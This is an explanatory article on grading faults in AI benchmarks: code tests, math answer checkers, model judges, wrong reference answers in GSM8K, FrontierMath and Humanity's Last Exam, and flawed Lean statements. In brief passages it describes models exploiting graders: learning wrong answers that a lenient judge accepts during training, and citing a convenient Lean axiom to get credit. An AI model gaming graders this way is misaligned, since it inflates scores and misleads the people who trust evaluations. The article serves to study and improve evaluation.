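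The 35% can be adjusted for the judges' errors with the correction formula from the first section. If the judges catch 78% of overly strict tasks and wrongly flag 4% of sound ones, the true share is (0.35 − 0.04)/(0.78 − 0.04), or about 42%. However, the 4% comes from SWE-bench Verified, because the researchers found no SWE-Bench Pro tasks that they could safely label as sound. If the judges wrongly flag 15% of sound SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the estimate falls to about 32%.

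Running code can settle some findings. *Veritas* (2026) describes an auditing system that confirms a fault only after running a counterexample against the real grader. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, it confirmed faults in 27 of 82 tasks this way. Including findings that came from reading alone raised the number to 62. Some of the 35 added tasks may well be faulty, but including such findings can evidently more than double the count. The system also tries to refute each finding. Of the 565 findings rejected at this step, 83% described intended behavior or overstated the severity.

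*Veritas* also examined DeepSWE, which the analytics firm Artificial Analysis adopted in June 2026 in place of SWE-Bench Pro. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks are original and have hand-written checks of observable behavior, so they do not reuse developers' tests. Yet in 36 of the 106 tasks that *Veritas* audited, the gold patch still gets full marks after one block of its changes is removed. In some cases the removed block may not have been necessary.

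This kind of proof works better for lenient tests than for strict ones. A wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too lenient. To show that a test is too strict, someone must first decide that a failing patch is correct, which again requires judging what the task text means.

Checking whether failing solutions agree with each other is an easy way to find possible grader errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which models restore or rebuild whole programs. The team documented 28 faults in their own graders, 24 of which rejected correct work, and in all but one case they had first blamed the model. In one task, three models produced the same currency amounts, which differed from the reference because the reference used a scale factor that the task text never defined.

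Independent mistakes rarely match exactly, so identical wrong answers suggest that the models interpreted the text the same way and the grader requires something else. The two agent setups that both returned "Sample.app" fit this pattern. Comparing failed solutions requires no new runs, because the solutions already exist. It doesn't detect low-coverage tests, though, because those let wrong solutions pass.

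Models can also share a mistake, and even a real fault may lie outside the reference answer. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, four solutions agreed on the area of a shape whose outline crosses itself, but the reference answer differed and was right. The program that generated the reference had repaired the outline before measuring the area, while the grading code had not, so they used different definitions of area.

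## Math graders that cannot tell when two answers are equal

Math graders compare a final answer with a reference answer, and they often fail to match answers that a student would see are equal at a glance.

### Four steps, each of which can fail

One problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has it with probability 1/5, independently of the others. The reference answer is 448/15625. Suppose a model correctly gives the equivalent decimal, ending its response with `\boxed{0.028672}`. Prompts usually tell models to put the final answer in `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX.

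An answer checker first has to find the answer in the model's response. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a checker that extracts the content of the last box, so it finds nothing if the model omits the box. If a problem has two solutions and the model boxes each one separately, the checker extracts only the second and rejects a complete answer. Some checkers have a fallback, such as the one in HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, which also looks near the word "answer". According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

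Next, the checker strips formatting, such as spaces, dollar signs and often units. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A checker that drops the units compares 3 with 180 and rejects a correct answer. It would also accept "3 minutes" for "3 hours".

The third step is parsing, which turns the text into an object that a program can calculate with. LaTeX describes how a formula looks, which doesn't always determine what it means. For example, (2, 3) can be a point or an interval. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference answer is C with a subscript n and a superscript 4, a common notation for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. The model's answer, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, is the same number, but a parser can easily interpret the reference as a variable raised to the fourth power. The intervals (0,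 +∞) and (0, ∞) are also the same, but a parser that can't handle the plus sign may return nothing.

Finally, the checker compares the two answers. It can compare them as strings, as numbers, or by algebra, which means subtracting one expression from the other and trying to simplify the difference to zero. Many checkers try several methods in turn. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a simplified version of the checker for the Qwen2.5-Math models, has tools for checking whether numbers are close and for simplifying symbolic expressions.

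The islands answer failed at this last step. Cai and colleagues report that an exact match rejected 0.028672 because the expected answer was the fraction 448/15625, which is exactly equal to it. A numeric comparison accepted the decimal.

### Why better algebra is not enough

In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always decide whether two formulas are equal if the formulas may combine a variable with functions such as sine, the exponential and the absolute value. This rarely matters for benchmarks, because most of their answers are numbers or polynomials, for which reliable methods exist. A checker is more likely to fail because it can't parse an answer or takes too long to simplify it.

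More seriously, whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. Huang and colleagues describe a problem that asks for an angle and has the reference answer π/4. A model answered 45°, which is correct, but no algebra turns the number 45 into π/4.

Checking for algebraic equality can also be too lenient. If a problem asks for the factors of x² − 1, a response that repeats x² − 1 is algebraically equal to the reference (x − 1)(x + 1), but it isn't factored.

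Graders need a tolerance when comparing numbers, because models round decimals. A relative tolerance of 0.0001 treats two numbers as equal if they differ by at most 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Xin tested a checker with this tolerance on answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. This makes the tolerance a bad choice for counting problems, where off-by-one mistakes are common and the answers are often large whole numbers.

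A stricter tolerance rejects more answers that have been rounded. The default in HKUST-NLP's checker is one part in a billion, which catches off-by-one errors in numbers up to about a billion but rejects 0.333333 for 1/3. CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier* instead rounds decimals to six places by default, so it accepts 0.0000001 for 0.0000002 because both round to zero. A sensible compromise would be to require exact equality when the reference is a whole number and allow a tolerance only for decimals.

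### How many correct answers the rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on responses to problems from four math training sets. The responses came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The checker from the training framework Verl mostly compares strings. The other two, the Qwen-Math checker and Hugging Face's Math-Verify, also parse LaTeX.

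Each checker's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 99%. Average *recall*, the share of correct answers that the checker accepted, was 0.86 for Verl's checker, 0.92 for Qwen-Math and 0.93 for Math-Verify. The checkers therefore rejected between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average, which is their false-negative rate.

GPT-4o labeled each answer as correct or incorrect. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples, but some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in GPT-4o's labels.

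The checkers did worst on the hardest of the four sets, where recall was between 0.78 and 0.88. They also rejected more correct answers from the strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues say this is because the stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to check. On science questions, whose answers take more varied forms, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58.

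Cai and colleagues used their rule-based checker to grade Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. The checker produced 52 false negatives and no false positives. Those 52 are 10.4% of all 500 answers, including the wrong ones, so the false-negative rate n, which is a share of correct answers only, must be higher.

A much larger figure, 38%, also appears in this literature. It comes from an audit reported by Gupta and Joshi, in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Xin and Cai and colleagues both cite it as a false-negative rate, but it is the share of *rejections* that were mistaken. If a model gets 85% of problems right and the checker rejects 10% of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones, then 36% of the checker's rejections are mistaken (8.5 of every 23.5). A false-negative rate of about 10% can therefore produce nearly the same figure.

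### Testing a checker with rewritten reference answers

Xin found a way to test checkers without anyone having to decide which answers are correct. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers by rules that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a period or a line break, using a different LaTeX command for the same fraction, or turning 1/2 into 2/4. A checker that rejects one of these rewrites has therefore made an error. The reference answer doesn't have to be right for its problem, because the test only compares it with a rewritten version of itself. The off-by-one test works in reverse. Adding 1 always changes a number, so a checker that accepts the new number as equal to the original has made an error.

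Xin tested two configurations of Math-Verify, a string normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project, and a "cascade" that compares answers as strings, then as numbers, then by algebra. Xin scored each grader only on the kinds of rewrites it is supposed to handle, and acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

Xin describes these results as coming from identical inputs, but two of the configurations weren't scored on some rewrites. For example, the string normalizer wasn't scored on sets or unreduced fractions, all of which it rejects. The second column of the table includes the omitted rewrites, using Xin's figures for them.

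| Configuration | Accepted, of the rewrites it should handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string normalizer | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

The normalizer no longer leads, but the gap between the best and worst configurations grows. The two Math-Verify configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a reader can't tell how answers were graded from the software's name alone.

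The graders also fail for different reasons. The cascade crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of correct rewrites, including every set and interval, but it never rejected one. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the default Math-Verify configuration. For example, it accepts `\frac{1}{2}` but rejects the same fraction followed by a period. These failures should be much easier to fix than problems with parsing difficult formulas, which Hugging Face had blamed for such errors.

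The acceptance rates can't be used as recall, though, because about half of the rewrites change only spaces or punctuation, and models produce such variants less often. When a model ends a sentence with a boxed answer, the period usually comes after the box, so the extraction step removes the period. A program that calls Math-Verify can also prepare the text first, as CAMEL-AI's does with an optional setting that wraps answers in LaTeX so that they parse.

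Xin calls the measured error a lower bound on the false-negative rate for real responses. This can't be right in general, because default Math-Verify rejected 20% of the rewrites, while Math-Verify rejected only about 7% of the correct responses in Huang and colleagues' test. The results also depend on the mix of reference answers, 2,000 of which Xin generated artificially to include enough sets and intervals. Without them, the gap between the best and worst configurations shrinks from 41 to 31 points, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the string normalizer.

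Xin also tried input that some checkers aren't built for, and did not count the rejections as errors. The string normalizer rejected every boxed answer because another program is supposed to remove the box first. Anyone who skipped that program would get a score near zero even for a perfect model.

### Judges that read the answer

A language model can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, so it is an obvious alternative to rule-based grading. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the reference answer and the answer being graded and asked whether they were equivalent. Its precision was between 0.98 and 1.00 and its recall between 0.88 and 0.95, about as good as the better rule-based checkers.

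The judge that Cai and colleagues tested on the 500 MATH answers did much worse. It accepted 168 wrong answers (33.6% of all 500) and rejected 81 correct ones (16.2%). At most 332 answers were therefore correct, so the judge's false-negative rate n was at least 81/332, or 24%, and the rule-based checker's was at least 52/332, or 16%. Since at least 81 answers were correct, at most 419 were wrong, so the judge's false-positive rate p was at least 168/419, or 40%.

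The checker made the model's score 10.4 points too low, and the judge made it 17.4 points too high.

Cai and colleagues describe giving the judge the problem and the model's solution but not the reference answer, which likely contributed to its poor result. The judge had to work out whether the solution was right, which is much harder than comparing two answers. Some judges accept empty responses.

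Gupta and Joshi's survey finds that model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores math solutions, was an exception in one study, where it accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Omni-MATH-2 and its two judges

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) compared two judges on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. Both judges had the reference answers. The benchmark's makers had trained a small model, Omni-Judge, to grade answers to the problems.

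First, a mathematician read every problem twice and edited 647 of them (14.6%). The edits range from repairing broken LaTeX to adding missing information, so 14.6% is not the share of problems that had been graded wrongly. More seriously, Ballon and colleagues tagged 247 problems as unsuitable for comparison with a reference answer, including 115 that ask for a proof, 61 that come with an image and 54 that ask for an estimate. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's own rules, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong. On 28 of the image problems, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to answer, and the second judge, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 replies wrong.

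Five models then solved the other 4,181 problems of the revised benchmark, called Omni-MATH-2, and both judges graded the answers:

| Model | Score by Omni-Judge | Score by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks third when Omni-Judge grades the answers and first when GPT-5 mini does. Its score differs by 6.5 points between the two graders, more than the gap between any two neighboring models in either ranking. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did but scored Kimi 3.9 points higher.

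To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. They set aside 14 cases in which the problem or the reference answer was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it failed to recognize that two answers were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference was 1/2 + √93/6.

Some cases were much harder. One reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two mathematicians proved these equal with help from several language models. GPT-5 mini correctly accepted GPT-5's answer.

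The 96.4% is the share of disagreements in which Omni-Judge was wrong, not its error rate across all answers. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misjudged about 270 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 6.5%, plus any that both judges got wrong.

These errors hardly changed GPT-5's score. The two judges disagreed on 338 answers, but their scores for GPT-5 differ by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers. Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals. Close agreement between two total scores is therefore weak evidence that either judge is reliable.

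The mathematicians reviewed only answers by GPT-5, which comes from the same company as GPT-5 mini. Gemini's first-place ranking is probably more accurate than its third-place ranking, but nobody checked the disputed Gemini answers that determine its rank.

### Combining rules with a judge

Rule-based graders rarely accept wrong answers, and model judges can recognize equal answers that the rules miss. Huang and colleagues combined the two by running Math-Verify first and using a judge only on the answers it rejected. With a small judge trained to compare answers, average recall rose from 0.93 to 0.99, while precision stayed at about 0.99. A weaker judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recognized only 72–78% of correct answers on its own, because small models can overthink easy comparisons, but it recognized 90–98% when combined with Math-Verify.

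But this arrangement keeps nearly all of the judge's false positives, because the judge still grades every wrong answer that the rules reject. With Cai and colleagues' two graders, all 168 false positives would remain, and the combination would reject at most 52 correct answers. The score would be between 23 and 34 points too high, a larger error than either grader produces alone.

So the judge needs a low false-positive rate, and high precision doesn't guarantee one. If 85% of the responses are correct and the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones, a judge with a precision of 0.98 still accepts about 11% of the wrong ones. False positives are a greater risk in training, where a model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

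Another option is to use several judges and look more closely at the answers they disagree on, as Ballon and colleagues recommend. For GPT-5 on Omni-MATH-2, that would have meant rechecking 338 answers, or 8%. Adding judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes.

### What to report with a score

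Xin recommends that every published score list the checker's name, version, extraction settings and runtime. The runtime matters because Math-Verify's behavior changes with the version of the parsing software it runs on. Xin also wants checker evaluations to report how often the checker returned no verdict, since a crash can otherwise be mistaken for a wrong answer.

The equivalent details for a model judge are the exact model, its prompt, and whether it saw the reference answer. Ballon and colleagues suggest attributing each result to a combination of dataset, model and judge, which would mean that scores from different judges aren't directly comparable.

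These details let others repeat the grading, but measuring its accuracy still requires a hand-marked sample of each model's responses. Publishing all the responses would also help, because anyone could then regrade them with a better checker without paying to run the models again.

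## Wrong reference answers in GSM8K, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

Even a grader that compares answers perfectly gives wrong verdicts when the reference answer is wrong or the question has no single right answer. Auditors have found such flaws in benchmarks ranging from grade-school arithmetic to research mathematics.

### School problems with ten stalls or twenty

GSM8K contains grade-school word problems with numerical reference answers. By early 2025, leading models got about 95% of them right, and some companies had stopped reporting the score. Many people assumed that errors in the benchmark caused most of the remaining failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

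They took questions from fifteen older benchmarks, six of them in math, and gave each question to several leading models. If any model's answer differed from the benchmark's, a person examined the question. If only the reference answer was wrong, they replaced it. If the question was contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, they removed it. They call the cleaned sets *platinum* benchmarks, meaning that a reliable model should be able to score 100%.

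Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 and corrected the reference answer of one. That makes 9% flawed, although the paper's introduction gives 5%.

One of the removed questions starts with ten stalls that hold 20 cows each. The owner buys 40 more cows and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls", and the model has to work out how many cows are in eight stalls. If there are twenty stalls, each gets two new cows and the answer is 8 × 22 = 176, but if there are ten, each gets four and the answer is 8 × 24 = 192.

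One wrong reference answer is in SVAMP, a similar set of school problems. In the problem, someone has 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. The question is how many bags of cookies there are. The correct answer is 14, but the reference answer is 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

Wrong reference answers are rare in school benchmarks. Of the 1,312 questions in the six math sets, Vendrow and colleagues removed 76 that were badly written and corrected the reference answers to only 7.

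Models don't always lose points on flawed questions, either. The 24 tested models made an average of 10.1 errors on the original 300 GSM8K questions and 5.2 on the cleaned set. So the 27 flawed questions caused about five errors per model, and a typical model gave the expected answer to the other 22. When a question could be read two ways, models probably tended to read it as its author did. Some may also have memorized the answers, since GSM8K had been public for years.

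The other half of the errors were real mistakes by the models. Every model got at least one of the cleaned GSM8K questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made one mistake each, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o made four.

Vendrow and colleagues also found a pattern in some of these mistakes. In one problem, 67 classrooms of 66 students go on a trip in buses with 6 seats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then rounded up to 738 because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". They generated more problems of this type and found that the model made the mistake more often when the answer had few divisors, and 20% of the time when it was prime. Because 9% of the benchmark was flawed, readers had no reason to suspect this pattern from the overall score.

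The benchmark itself caused 77% of the errors in SVAMP, 48% in GSM8K and 5% in the high-school math questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. So it isn't safe to assume that a model's last few errors on an old benchmark are the benchmark's fault, or the model's.

### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath's problem writers were far more qualified. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced hundreds of unpublished problems, written with help from more than 60 mathematicians, that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. The answers are exact objects such as large integers, matrices or symbolic expressions. In Epoch AI's tests, a model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, which avoids most of the trouble other graders have recognizing that two differently written answers are equal. Reviewers also checked that a guess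 would have no more than a 1% chance of being right.

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed a second time, and about 1 in 20 of those problems had an error. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this error rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks. At the time, no model solved more than 2% of the problems.

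More errors emerged as models improved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, in January 2026 the institute found faults in two of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. One fault was in the grader, which had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several configurations of GPT-5.2, and the other was in the problem statement. Epoch AI also corrected one of the few public problems, for which several models had given the answer 281718171540. That answer was correct for the problem as written, but not for the one its author had intended.

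In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After a human review, Epoch AI released version 2 on June 12. The changelog on the *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems, together 42% of the original 350.

Comparing the same model's scores on both versions gives an idea of how these errors affected scores. The version 1 scores below come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the version 2 scores come from a benchmark newsletter, The Aggregate Digest (2026).

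| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro on version 1 | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro on version 2 | 82% | 59% |

The scores cover only the private problems. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 145 of 290 problems before the corrections and 235 of 285 after. Removing five problems explains only about one percentage point of the increase. If the two runs were otherwise comparable, nearly all of the 90 additional solved problems must be among the corrected ones, of which there are at most 123. So the model could solve most of the corrected problems once their statements and reference answers were right.

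This means that the errors were mostly false negatives. If false positives had been more common, the corrections would have lowered the score. Assuming there were no false positives, the score formula from the first section gives 0.50 = 0.82 × (1 − n), so the false-negative rate n was about 39%. That is close to the 43% of Tiers 1–3 problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed, which suggests that most of the errors it fixed would make a correct solution fail.

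The benchmark's design makes this result likely, because its answers are so hard to guess that a wrong solution will hardly ever match a wrong reference answer unless the model repeats the author's mistake. In a multiple-choice exam, by contrast, wrong answers regularly match a wrong answer key and get points.

Only 172 of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1–3 needed no change. If the grader rejected every correct answer to the others, a model could score at most 57% by solving problems correctly. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% before the correction was close to that maximum.

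Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores generally rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. This would be expected if the false-negative rate was similar for every model, but rankings could also survive fairly large differences in that rate if the models' scores were far apart.

### What OpenAI paid for and can see

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and competes on it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about the arrangement.

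When GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI withholds the rest to compare results on the two groups. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI did not consider either difference statistically significant.

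A model that had memorized the stored solutions would have reproduced the wrong ones too, and the corrections in Version 2 would have lowered its score. GPT-5.4 Pro's score instead rose by 32 points in Tiers 1–3, so memorized answers can't explain much of its earlier score. OpenAI could still benefit less directly, for example by choosing training material that resembles the problems.

### Why the reviewers missed so much

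If errors were as common in 2024 as the later audit found, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight of them (5% versus 42%). The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the benchmark later grew and added Tier 4, and some of the 135 corrections may be minor. But the gap is much too large for these differences to explain fully.

One likely reason is that a reviewer who follows the author's argument tends to accept the same unstated assumption or miss the same special case. Solving the problem independently would be a better test, but for these problems that can take a specialist several days. When the reference is only an exact final answer, a small arithmetic slip also makes it useless, even though a mathematician could still judge a proof with the same slip to be sound.

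Ordinary use of the benchmark didn't expose the errors either. When models fail 98% of the problems, the benchmark's makers can't learn anything about a reference answer from another failure. A failure is a reason to suspect the reference answer only when the model can solve most of the sound problems.

Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the problems. Epoch AI may not share OpenAI's problems without written permission, whereas outsiders could read SWE-bench's tasks and so found many of its faults. Errors in public problems can still take months to correct. The misstated public problem was in a set dated February 2025, and Epoch AI corrected it almost eleven months later.

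Models have now solved most of the corrected FrontierMath benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 when Epoch AI tested it in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a Tier 4 score of 98% for that model, which leaves about one problem in the tier unsolved.

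These scores are evidence that most of the reference answers are now right. Two solvers who independently arrive at the same large integer have probably both solved the problem. Claude Fable 5's score is the more useful evidence because its developer, Anthropic, doesn't have OpenAI's access to the solutions. But the check is partly circular if models supplied some of the corrected answers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

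Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, including math. Researchers at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on the benchmark, audited all of them in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They divided each question into three parts: the problem, the final answer and the *rationale*, which is the question writer's explanation of the answer.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each part, and several models tried each question eight times. Internal reviewers then weighed this evidence and confirmed 668 questions without changes. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable, and a final reviewer chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

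The reviewers could not establish whether the remaining 689 questions, or 28%, were valid. They kept these in the release as a separate group, labeled with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Some depend on unstated conventions, and others on points that the experts still disagreed about. Anyone who wants a cleaner score can use only the other 1,811.

Many of the 1,143 revisions (46% of the benchmark) didn't affect grading because they changed only the rationale, which the grader doesn't use. The number of questions whose problem or answer changed can be estimated from the models' scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those questions and 9.9 points on the whole text-only benchmark. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 26% of the text-only benchmark. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%.

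The math questions have clearer faults than most. Among those that failed the first stage, more than 92% had a valid problem statement, but 37% had an invalid answer and 66% an invalid rationale. The reviewers could not judge only about 4% of the answers in this group, compared with about two thirds or more in physics, engineering and the humanities. If math questions failed the first stage as often as the rest, about 27% of all math answers in the benchmark were faulty. Most of these were incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted. In GSM8K, by comparison, Vendrow and colleagues had to correct only one reference answer in 300.

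Some corrections are debatable. One question concerns *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The larger model accepts a piece with probability min(1, P/Q), where P and Q are the probabilities that the larger and the smaller model assign to it. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since P then equals Q. That is right in theory, but the original answer describes something that can happen on real hardware, so the problem is at least partly that the question didn't specify whether it meant theory or practice.

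On the full text-only benchmark, scores rose by 8 to 12 points, and the models' ranking did not change. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than most of its competitors did, so there is no sign that the Alibaba team's revisions favored its own model.

The audit seems to have missed some faults. After the revisions, GPT-5.2 solved 52% of the changed questions but only about 40% of the others. This is probably because reviewers can find and repair faults more easily in questions that models can solve, using the models' answers to locate the mistake, rather than because the questions with errors were easier to begin with. The unchanged questions also include the 689 uncertain ones, some of which may be impossible to answer as written.

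### Faults that model disagreement can't reveal

Using models' answers to find errors saves reviewers a great deal of work. On GSM8K, where models are right about 95% of the time, reviewers can focus on the few questions where a model's answer differs from the reference answer. But Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that if every model gives the same wrong answer as the reference, nobody examines the question. They therefore describe their counts as lower bounds.

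A typical model gave the expected answer on about 82% of the flawed GSM8K questions. If ten models each did so independently, all ten would agree with the benchmark on 14% of such questions, and the search would miss them. The real share could be much higher, because models learn from similar texts and tend to read an ambiguous sentence the same way. The 82% also comes only from questions on which at least one model had disagreed with the benchmark, so it leaves out any flawed questions on which all the models agreed with it.

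Contamination makes wrong reference answers harder to detect, because a model that has memorized a benchmark repeats its errors. A more contaminated benchmark therefore appears to have fewer of them. Known wrong answers can also help test for memorization. For example, a model that answers 2 bags of cookies when the question mentions 14 bags may have seen the answer before, or it may have misread the question as asking for cookies per bag.

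On very hard benchmarks, the search fails for a different reason. Models get most questions wrong, so nearly every question has at least one answer that differs from the reference, and reviewers would have to examine almost all of them. *HLE-Verified* suggests that a model's confidence could help narrow the search. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues later changed, models had often been confident in answers that the grader rejected. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and correctness, fell from 63 to 28 after the revisions. A reference answer is therefore more suspect when a model contradicts it confidently than when it does so hesitantly. By contrast, when reviewers repaired faulty problem statements, models' confidence rose by 2 to 11 percentage points.

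The method also misses most false positives, as OpenAI's audit of failed tasks did in SWE-bench Verified, so corrections of this kind nearly always raise scores. If Epoch AI's review relied on models' solutions in a similar way, FrontierMath scores rose partly because errors that had helped the models were harder to find. There were probably few such errors, because FrontierMath's answers are very hard to guess.

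The person who examines a flagged question can also be wrong. The cleaned set of MMLU questions shares 100 questions with MMLU-Redux, a separate revision by 14 experts, and the two agree on 99 of them. According to Vendrow and colleagues, one of the experts had replaced a correct answer to the remaining question with an incorrect one.

Auditors could estimate how much such a search misses by having experts solve a random sample of the questions that no model flagged, without seeing the reference answers. This resembles the blind re-implementation used for SWE-Bench Pro V2. Checking school problems this way would take an afternoon, but even 30 FrontierMath problems could take months of specialists' time.

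### Formal proofs still need the right statement

Some math benchmarks avoid reference answers by stating each problem in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and requiring a proof. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step, so nobody has to decide whether two expressions are equal.

This makes it possible to test models on problems that no one has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, selected them for their significance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). In the first run, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, it solved five.

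The kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone mistranslated the problem into Lean, a valid proof can answer a different question. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from a Google project that collects formal conjectures, and AI wrote the other 18. These passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warned that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

Experience with older benchmarks justifies the warning. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five sets of formal problems and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and the program certified 398 of these as faults, for instance with a counterexample.

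Neither number is an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several variants, one statement can trigger several checks, and many findings are only warnings. Of the 398 certified faults, 199 are cases where ProverBench used an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A model can get credit by citing an axiom that matches the goal.

Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic. To give every expression a value, Lean defines 2/0 as 0, and for natural numbers it defines 2 − 3 as 0. The claim that n − 1 is smaller than n for every natural number n is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, because 0 − 1 is 0. A translator who overlooks these definitions can turn a true theorem into a false Lean statement.

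Sometimes the error is already in the original problem. One ProverBench problem gives the general solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with u = y − 2x. The left side should be u + x√3. For example, x = 0 and y = 1 solve the equation and give u = 1. The correct left side is then 1, which is (2 + √3)⁰, but ProverBench's left side is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. No correct proof can exist, so this is the formal counterpart of a wrong reference answer.

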